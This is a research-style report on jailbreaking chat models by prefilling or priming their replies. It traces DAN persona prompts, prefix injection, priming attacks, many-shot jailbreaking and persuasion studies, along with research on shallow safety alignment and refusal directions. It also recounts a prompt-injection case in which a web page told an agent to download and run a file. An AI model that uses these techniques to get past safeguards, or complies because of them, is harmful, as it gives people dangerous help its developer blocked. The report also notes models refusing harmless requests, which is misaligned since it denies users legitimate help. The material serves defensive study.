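# Jailbreaking chat models by starting their answer for them: how the method arose, why it returned and how developers responded

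## How a chat model writes a reply, and who controls its first words

A jailbreak is any input that gets a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if its reply seems to have already started helping. Some jailbreaks exploit this through priming, which means placing words in the model's reply or in earlier turns of the conversation so that the model acts as if it had already agreed. The most direct form of priming is a prefill, in which the user writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues from there.

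Prefill began as a convenience for programmers, and most of its uses are harmless. Both the harmless and the harmful uses work because of how a chat model produces text.

### A chat is one long text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) writes the probability of the token at step *t* as $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where *x* is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. The opening of a reply therefore affects what follows, just as the request does. The model can't delete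 a token once it has been added, so if a reply starts badly, the model can only write something better next.

Chat models also work by continuing a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, says the one thing a programmer has to grasp is that all such models do this, "whether chat-trained or not". Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text, then usually train it further on text laid out as conversations. Special tokens mark where each message starts or stops and who is speaking. *Chat templates* compares two models built on the same base. One model's format puts markers around the user's messages, while the other's labels each speaker, and either model would do far worse with the other's markers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these tokens have no meaning of their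 own and that the model learns to treat them as structure. One of them marks the end of the text and stops generation.

Before the model answers, the software normally adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A lot of other text may come before that marker. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, divide a model's input into layers: a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the application's developer; the earlier turns of the conversation; the user's current message; and descriptions of any tools the model can use, with the results they return. The earlier turns include the assistant's, so a programmer who assembles the history can insert assistant messages that the model never wrote. The tokens don't record who supplied these messages,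 and the model could at most infer it from the wording.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, as part of the same sequence of text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released for anyone to download in August 2025, put the reasoning and the answer shown to the user in separate labelled channels. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives an order of precedence for conflicting instructions, with system messages first, then the developer's, the user's, the assistant's own and finally those from tools. The models learned this order in training, and no separate program enforces it.

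### What safety training adds

A base model has learned to continue almost any kind of text, including text its developer does not want it to produce. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines refusal as the mechanism by which a model gives a non-informative response to a query. It notes that developers can build refusal into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) after the main training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer further training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used what it calls deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

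Refusals tend to begin with the "no" and then give reasons. In an example from Struppek and colleagues, a model asked about chemical weapons declines in its first sentence, then explains that such weapons are illegal under a treaty that 193 countries have ratified. The researchers write that safety training often works by making refusal tokens highly probable immediately after a harmful prompt. On this account, the probability of a refusal depends on the text that comes before it.

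MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight models on 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe responses 11.08% of the time without an attack and 18.65% with one. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreak and refused for that reason, or perhaps because they could not make sense of the rewritten prompt. Neither percentage is exact, because the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Still, the models did not always refuse harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak's success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for the unaltered requests.

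### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and altered weights

Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt written to bypass a system's safeguards and get what it would normally refuse to provide. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the term more loosely for any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including filters outside the model. Under both definitions, the person making the request wants the forbidden answer.

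Prompt injection, which people often confuse with jailbreaking, hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes it as an attack on applications built on language models, and gives an example from 2024. The security researcher Johann Rehberger set up a web page whose text told any AI agent reading it to download a file and run it. A Claude-based agent that could operate a desktop computer was vulnerable. The victim of such an attack is the agent's user, who may have asked for nothing harmful. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the weakness exists because the model receives the developer's instructions and the incoming text in the same form.

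Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* distinguishes the two attacks by what they target. Injection overrides the developer's instructions in the prompt, while jailbreaking bypasses the model's safety mechanisms. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of security threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. This report keeps the distinction because the remedies differ. Better refusals do little to protect an agent that receives a harmless-looking instruction from the wrong source.

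A third route is to change the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples of compliance. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, reports that a little fine-tuning is often enough to get past refusal. Developers who test only the version they release therefore miss part of the danger, which is the central criticism in OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Fine-tuning takes data, computing power and some skill, whereas a prefill needs only a few words at the start of the reply and leaves the weights unchanged.

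### Prefill as an ordinary feature

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, an older guide for developers, gives the example of a programmer who wants Claude to read a product description and return the name, size, price and colour as JSON, a format that other software can read directly. When asked in the usual way, Claude writes a sentence before the data and a paragraph after it about what it has done, and a program must strip out both. The programmer can avoid this by starting Claude's reply with an opening curly bracket. Text that starts that way almost always continues as data, so Claude supplies the rest of the object with no preamble.

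To start a reply for the model, the software leaves the assistant's turn open instead of closing it with an end marker, and the model continues from the last token as it would from any other. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* describes a prefix as text that the model does not generate but that is still part of its input. The output may contain only the new text. A programmer using Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode*, the equivalent for the Kimi models, therefore has to add the supplied text, such as an opening bracket, back to the start of the output.

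Prefixes have many other uses. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to get only code, by opening the reply with the marker for a Python block and stopping when the block closes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentions skipping introductions and resuming replies that broke off partway. Prefixes are also popular for role-play, where each reply starts with the character's name. Mistral's examples include a pirate who must always speak French, even to users who write in English. The model does not always follow a system prompt asking for this, but a short French opening makes it much more reliable. The prefix *Assistant Pirate Français* can replace the whole system prompt, though Mistral recommends using both because a prefix alone can give erratic results.

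Anthropic lists steering around *unnecessary* refusals, where a model refused a legitimate request, among developers' uses of prefill. Mistral's guide demonstrates the feature as a defence. When a hostile prompt tries to make a model ignore its instructions, a reply that opens with a promise to answer with care is much harder to subvert. The guide notes at the end that the same principle can get a model to answer where it would normally refuse. Both uses work in the same way, and the feature has no setting that distinguishes them.

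When a model reasons before answering, the user can write the start of either the reasoning or the final answer. Hugging Face notes that text placed in the final answer closes the reasoning before the model has generated anything, so the model cannot add to it. Text placed in the reasoning leaves it open, and the model continues reasoning from what the user wrote. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers both options to paying customers.

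### Who can write the first words

Whether a user can prefill a reply depends on where the model runs. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever does so controls the whole sequence of tokens, including the start of the assistant's turn. Struppek and colleagues describe prefilling as something open-weight models support natively. Common software also makes it easy to do. For example, if the last message in a conversation belongs to the assistant, one of Hugging Face's standard tools treats it as a prefill and continues it.

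The company behind a closed-weight model keeps the parameters on its own computers. Customers send text through an API (a programming interface) and can prefill a reply only if the company accepts an unfinished assistant message. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral document the feature for their own services, and Groq offers it, as *Assistant Message Prefilling*, for the text models it hosts. Anthropic stopped accepting prefills on the final assistant turn starting with its Claude 4.6 models, but its earlier models still accept them.

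People who use a chat website cannot prefill the model's reply, because the site puts whatever they type into a user turn and opens the assistant's turn itself. They can ask the model to begin with certain words, but the model still has to generate those words and can refuse from the first token, whereas a prefill puts them in the reply before the model starts generating.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

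Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model's weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add other safeguards around it. One classifier, a separate detector, can screen the request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the model's reasoning as well, and allow for detectors that read its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The company can also monitor for repeated jailbreak attempts and ban the accounts behind them. These safeguards don't depend on the model refusing, so if a prefill gets a harmful answer out of the model, a filter on the output may still stop it.

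Once companies learn of a jailbreak in a model they serve, they can usually fix it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The fix then applies to every customer at once.

Developers can add these layers when they keep a model's weights closed, but the layers don't always work well. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four companies' flagship models, looking for any that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

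Downloaded weights don't include filters or account bans, because filters are separate programs and bans are decisions about who may use a service. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can rebuild these protections, and OpenAI tells those who deploy gpt-oss that in some settings they will need to. OpenAI called its safety document for gpt-oss a model card instead of a system card because other people would decide what system surrounded the model. Someone running the weights at home can leave the filters out or switch them off, and OpenAI concedes that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. That leaves only the model's refusal training, and the same user can write the first words of every reply.

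## From role-play prompts to primed replies, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people began testing its refusals within days. In *A new AI game*, published on 4 December, Willison (2022) described asking it for ideas for crimes. The chat website did not let users prefill a reply, but they could describe a different speaker and ask ChatGPT to answer as that speaker.

### A character without rules

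A 22-year-old electrical engineering student posted the best-known of these prompts on Reddit that December. It described a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT would normally decline to give an opinion of Hitler, but offered one as DAN. The student told Business Insider that other users were building deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, whereas DAN was supposed to be neutral. The student complained that the restrictions also blocked material that probably should have been allowed.

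As OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT, users rewrote the DAN prompt. According to Vice, version 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023 and version 6.0 three days later, when OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. Writing jailbreaks became a hobby, and Alex Albert ran a website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors voted on which prompts worked best. Fortune (2023) traced the word "jailbreak" to iPhone owners who got around Apple's restrictions to install their own apps. A researcher it interviewed compared the hobbyists to the people who hacked telephone systems in the 1950s.

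In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and classified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, most of which shared only one. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 over about eight months. DAN and its close variants were the earliest and most widespread group of jailbreaks. Later groups added fictional worlds, a pretend "developer mode", or a second character who contradicted the first. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, but longer jailbreaks were not reliably more successful.

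The researchers then tried 55 of the prompts on six models, using 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, the average attack success rate (the share of requests for which an attack obtains real help) was 69%. Without a jailbreak, the model answered the same questions 41% of the time, because it rarely refused some categories, such as political lobbying and legal opinions. In the illegal-activity category, where it usually refused, the prompts raised the rate from 5% to 52%.

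By November 2023 most of the prompts had stopped working. OpenAI's new version of GPT-3.5 cut their average success rate to 10%, though it answered the plain questions about as often as before. When Shen and colleagues attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, the model refused those too, which led them to suspect an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Small changes of wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, so whatever OpenAI had added seems to have detected familiar prompts more than harmful requests.

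### Asking the model to open with agreement

DAN prompts often told the model to begin its answer with DAN's name, much as the harmless role-play prefixes described earlier do. This instruction turned out to matter more than the character. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) dropped the character and kept the instruction about first words. They called the method prefix injection. The user asks the model to start its reply with a particular line that sounds like agreement, rather than prefilling the reply.

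They attributed the result to what they called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. In prefix injection, the prompt tells the model to begin with a cheerful opening line. Writing that line is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes it. The line then becomes part of $y_{<t}$, the reply so far, on which every later token depends. In the text from which the model first learned language, people who have just agreed enthusiastically to do something seldom refuse in the next sentence, so the model is now more likely to continue with the answer than to refuse.

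To test this, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 gave forbidden help on seven of them (22%) when the prompt dictated an agreeing first line, two (6%) when it dictated a plain greeting, and one (3%) with no jailbreak. The numbers are small, but the comparison with the greeting is informative because both prompts specified how the reply should start and differed only in what the first words implied.

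A second pair of prompts gave a similar result. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests when the instructions ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when the researchers reversed those instructions to encourage apologies and caveats. The researchers argue that following the instructions makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely, so the model starts an answer, and that its training on ordinary text then favours completing it.

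### Abilities that safety training did not cover

Competing objectives can't explain jailbreaks that work without pressuring the model to agree. For these, Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, mismatched generalization. A model learns language from an enormous, varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform one, so it picks up abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If someone writes a harmful request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not include, the model may comply when it would normally refuse.

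Their clearest example was a standard computer encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand encoded requests, but GPT-4 could, and it refused them less often than the same requests in English. The more capable model therefore had a weakness that the smaller one lacked. One result connects the two explanations. Disguising the model's reply as well as the request worked better than disguising the request alone, which the researchers took as a sign that refusal depends partly on what the model has already written.

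The researchers argued that more data and larger models would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. They pointed to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 built on. Its training objective rewarded answers that people preferred, but penalised the model for moving too far from the base model and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the model's tendency to continue a text was therefore deliberate. Larger models might even make mismatched generalization worse, by adding abilities faster than safety training covers them. The researchers concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot block an encoded request that it cannot read.

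The theory gives a reason for the weakness to exist but doesn't predict which prompt will work on which model. In their own tests, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused all 32 requests under prefix injection, so training could evidently stop that prompt even if the underlying conflict remained. Claude also resisted role-play. Of four popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, three failed on every request and the fourth worked on 9%, whereas the best of the four worked on 75% with GPT-4. But under these prompts Claude also refused a harmless test question, as the later GPT-3.5 did, and other methods worked on it. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks tested got help from Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4.

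The evidence for both causes is also indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, because they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for particular failures were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the idea of mismatched generalization to test whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed when combined.

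### Writing the opening instead of asking for it

Prefix injection works only if the model follows the instruction to write the opening. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, showed that an automated search could find text to add to a harmful request that made a model likely to begin by agreeing. The added text did not have to make sense to a human reader. Like prefix injection, the search targeted the first line of the reply.

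Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip the search and supply that line directly. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on Meta's Llama 2 and called it a priming attack. The smallest chat version gave harmful answers to none of 485 requests without priming and to 66% with it, according to an automated judge.

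The 66% is probably too low. One of the researchers read the same model's answers and counted 91% as harmful. The automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard, seemed to give too much weight to apologies, so it classed some answers as safe when they gave harmful material and then expressed regret. The human count included any answer with some substantial harmful content, even if the model backtracked afterwards. Vega and colleagues did not score quality, and noticed that some of the "successful" answers were vague or wrong, so neither figure shows how often the model gave useful answers.

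They also suggested that the attack works because safety training usually uses examples containing whole responses, which give a model little practice at continuing from a harmful reply that someone else has begun. This explanation anticipated the later idea of shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Some of the models they tested were more vulnerable than others, and they thought differences in safety training might explain why.

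Vega and colleagues noted that a service can prevent this form of priming, whether its model is open or closed, by not letting users start the reply. Anthropic's API let users do this at the time, and in 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion reported that this feature, called prefill, could get past the refusals of the Claude models then available.

### Hundreds of earlier answers

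Even when prefill is blocked, attackers can still manipulate the rest of the conversation. A model that reads a transcript in which the assistant has answered a series of harmful questions may answer the next one too. Researchers had already tried this with a handful of invented exchanges. In 2023, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (the length of a long essay) to the length of several novels in some models.

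In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper from a team led by Anthropic, Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts with hundreds of invented exchanges. Claude 2.0 still refused after five exchanges but consistently produced harmful answers after 256, and the rate was still climbing at the longest prompts tested, nearly 70,000 tokens. On a set of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to draw harmful answers from models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral as well. The basic version works only through an API, not on a chat website.

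The most useful result for defenders was a regularity in how the effect grows. For *n* examples, the researchers found that

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, so it falls as the reply becomes more likely. *C* sets the level from which it falls, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and *K* is its lower limit. If *K* is zero, the relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If α is also 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, four times as many examples would halve the left side, raising a probability of one in 10,000 to one in 100.

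A curve like this lets researchers estimate how long a prompt would have to be for an attack to work, even when every attempt they can run fails. Models follow the same kind of curve when they learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning, so the jailbreak probably uses a general skill that developers want to keep. This explanation is supported by the finding that examples on a mix of subjects could prepare the model to answer a question on a new subject, while examples from one unrelated subject could not, as though the model needed variety to see compliance as the general pattern. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and therefore needed fewer of them.

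### What slowed many-shot prompting

The formula also shows why training models to resist these prompts had limited effect. Anil and colleagues trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts of this kind containing up to ten examples each. The training raised *C*, so short attacks became less likely to succeed, but it left α almost unchanged. If we ignore *K*, the number of examples needed to bring the left side down to a level *L* is $(C/L)^{1/\alpha}$. If α is 0.5 and *C* doubles, an attacker needs four times as many examples, but a long enough prompt will still succeed. Ordinary safety training had the same limitation, whether the model learned from sample answers or from rewards.

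Such a delay can be useful if a model accepts only a limited amount of text, because its developer may be able to make the attack require more examples than will fit. The researchers doubted that this would work in the long run, because combining many-shot prompting with other jailbreaks, including Wei's request for an agreeing first line, reduced the number of examples needed. A lasting fix would have to bring α close to zero or raise the floor *K*, and none of their training methods did either.

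Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better. On requests involving deception, with 205 examples in each prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals lowered this only to 54%, whereas adding written warnings before and after the incoming text lowered it to 2%. The researchers had not yet checked how the warnings affected ordinary uses with long prompts. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the research, reported that the company had briefed other developers beforehand and had put some mitigations into its own systems. Shortening the context window would also have stopped the attack, but it would have removed the long inputs that customers wanted.

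### One small request first

Many-shot prompting uses answers that the model never gave. In an ordinary conversation, a user can get a real answer to a mild request first, then ask for something the model would normally refuse. Researchers associated with the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania tested this technique as part of a study of seven principles of persuasion, drawn from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the research. One of the principles is commitment, people's tendency to act consistently with what they have already agreed to do.

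Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning stage. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across all seven persuasion principles, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. Commitment had the most striking effect. The model used a particular insult 19% of the time when asked directly, but every time when it had first agreed to use a milder one. The experiment showed that one harmless exchange could change what the model did next, though an insult is not a very dangerous output.

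The team then ran a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), on three newer models with a reasoning stage: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked about six regulated substances, and for each of the seven principles they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar one that did not. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance and prompt, for a total of 126,000. An AI judge rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people.

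| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The average gain was 16 percentage points, less than half that in the first study. Meincke and colleagues took this to mean that reasoning models are more resistant but not immune, and reported that the models sometimes identified attempts at flattery while reasoning. The gains aren't directly comparable, because the second study also dropped the easy request for an insult.

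The percentages also don't show how often these models help with dangerous requests in general. After a pilot, the researchers chose substances that the models discussed only some of the time, so that persuasion could make a difference. The middle column also varies, from 19% to 57%, although the requests were always about the same six substances. The framing of the question therefore mattered a great deal even without persuasion, and the researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles.

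The commitment result is the closest to priming. In the researchers' example, the model first answers a question about a related but easier substance, then gets the question it would otherwise refuse. The comparison prompt has no earlier exchange, so the 36-point difference combines the effects of the model's previous compliance and of an earlier conversation about chemistry. A control in which the model had discussed chemistry without giving instructions would help to separate them.

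Meincke and colleagues say they do not know why persuasion works. Their best guess is that models absorb patterns of human behaviour from text, and that people who rate answers during training reward socially agreeable ones. The many-shot results suggest that commitment may work more simply, because an earlier compliant answer makes another more probable, without anything like a wish to be consistent. That wouldn't explain authority or unity, where the model has not yet complied with anything. *Automating Deception* (2025) also reports an effect from conversation history, with earlier turns raising the average success of jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT models.

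### Older prompts on newer models

The persona prompts have lost the most effectiveness over time. *ForgeDAN* (2025) includes hand-written DAN prompts as a baseline, and they succeeded between 4% and 41% of the time on four later models. Those rates are well below the ones from early 2023, though the models and requests were different. The prompts still worked fairly often on the weakest of the four models.

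*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test of 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. The methods included DAN, prompts with a few invented examples, and conversations that escalate gradually. They generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Small models sometimes resisted better than large ones, but often only because they failed to follow a complicated prompt. The test did not include full-length many-shot prompting or Zou's automated search, so the decline may not apply to them.

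Part of the apparent decline also comes from stricter scoring. Huang and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. Several methods did much worse under this rule than in the papers that introduced them, because a model could sound willing and then write about something else. On 330 responses that people had labelled, one earlier judge counted almost any agreeable answer as a success, while another, based on the method Shen and colleagues had used for DAN, missed every real success. Success rates from 2023 and 2026 are therefore hard to compare directly, and the best evidence that models have improved comes from studies that ran the same test on old and new versions.

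## Why a few opening words can undo a refusal

The persona prompts of 2023 tried to talk a model out of refusing. A prefill supplies the words that would otherwise have been the refusal, and two short formulas capture the difference. The first describes an ordinary reply:

$$y_t \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As before, *x* is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, while *M* is the model and $y_t$ is the token at step *t*. The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary, and the sign ~ means that the software picks one according to its probability. Now suppose the user fixes the first *k* tokens. Struppek and colleagues write these as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, with a hat to show that the model did not choose them. The model's own writing starts at token *k* + 1:

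$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The model and the request are the same in both formulas. Only the text after the request has changed.

To see what protection this removes, we can split the probability of a particular harmful reply *h* into its first *k* tokens and the rest:

$$P_M(h \mid x) = P_M(h_{\le k} \mid x) \times P_M(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering either the probability that the model begins it or the probability that the model continues it once begun. A prefill sets the first probability to 1, so only the second still protects against harm. A model might never write the first token of a harmful answer but always complete the answer if that token is already there. It would pass any test that used ordinary requests, but would give the harmful answer whenever someone supplied that token.

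### Safety training that stops after the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used that extreme case to explain what they called shallow safety alignment, and argued that real models come close to it. Their paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

The researchers first measured how refusals begin. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the smallest Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model from Google opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then added refusal openings to the answers of the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training. Without an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With one, the rates fell to between 1.0% and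 16.4%, depending on the model and the wording. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that people who have just declined to help rarely go on to help. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words likely.

To find out whether existing models relied on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

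$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the safety-trained model favours tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For example, if the safety-trained model gives a refusal word a probability of 90%, the base model gives it 1%, and both split the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions, the divergence is about 3.8, using natural logarithms.

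The researchers had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. The chat model and the base model then each predicted the next token at every position in these answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the two models' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as a model without safety training would.

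Tests with prefilled answers confirmed this. The Llama 2 chat model gave almost no harmful answers when given harmful requests directly. When its answer began with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the attack success rate was 42.1%, as judged by GPT-4. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase. Even with 40 tokens, about 43% of the continuations were not harmful, which suggests that some protection remained beyond the opening.

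Like Vega and colleagues, Qi's team attributed the problem to training on sample refusals that never show a model how to turn back from a harmful start. Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this, because it scores replies that the model itself has written. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so there are almost none to penalise. The same explanation applies to some jailbreaks that don't use prefills. Zou's automated search also targets the first few tokens of the reply, and someone who samples many replies may eventually get one that doesn't start with a refusal.

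Later measurements also link deeper safety training to resistance to prefills. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training method that, averaged across three models, reduced the probability of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as much as standard training did. The method also made prefills less effective. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow.

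### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what a model does after it begins to comply. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request at the outset 99% of the time. If it does begin to comply, a complete answer takes ten sentences, and the model has a 5% chance of turning back at each one. It then finishes the answer with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In ordinary use the model begins to comply only 1% of the time, so it gives a complete harmful answer about 0.6% of the time. If a user writes the start of a compliant answer for it, that rises to about 60%.

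| Chance of turning back at each sentence (invented) | Complete answer, ordinary request | Complete answer, start fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If the developer raises the initial refusal rate from 99% to 99.9%, the ordinary rate at a 5% chance of turning back drops to 0.06%, but the rate with a fixed start stays at 60%. It is also hard to tell the rows apart by testing plain requests. In a test of 330 requests, the model in the top row would give about two complete harmful answers and the one in the bottom row would almost certainly give none, so both would look safe.

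The example assumes that the model is equally likely to start refusing at every sentence. Qi's results suggest that a refusal is most likely just after the opening and becomes less likely as harmful text builds up, since lengthening the opening from five tokens to ten raised the success rate by nine points. An answer that stops after six sentences may also do harm, so requiring all ten is a strict test of success.

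### Recognising harm and refusing to help

A prefilled opening might make the model stop representing the request as harmful, or the model might still represent it as harmful but not refuse. Researchers can investigate this by reading and changing the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. We can picture these numbers at any point in the text as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction.

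Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions, and one Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

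Describing refusal as a single direction now looks too simple. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and found a different direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a common core, with variations for particular cases.

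Arditi's method compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so the direction it found could have represented either the harm itself or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a distinct direction for each. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction led it to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing its judgement of the instruction. A model can therefore classify a request as harmless and still refuse it. Jailbreaks concern the opposite case, in which a model classifies a request as harmful but complies. As *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, Zhao's team found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while leaving the judgement of harm in place.

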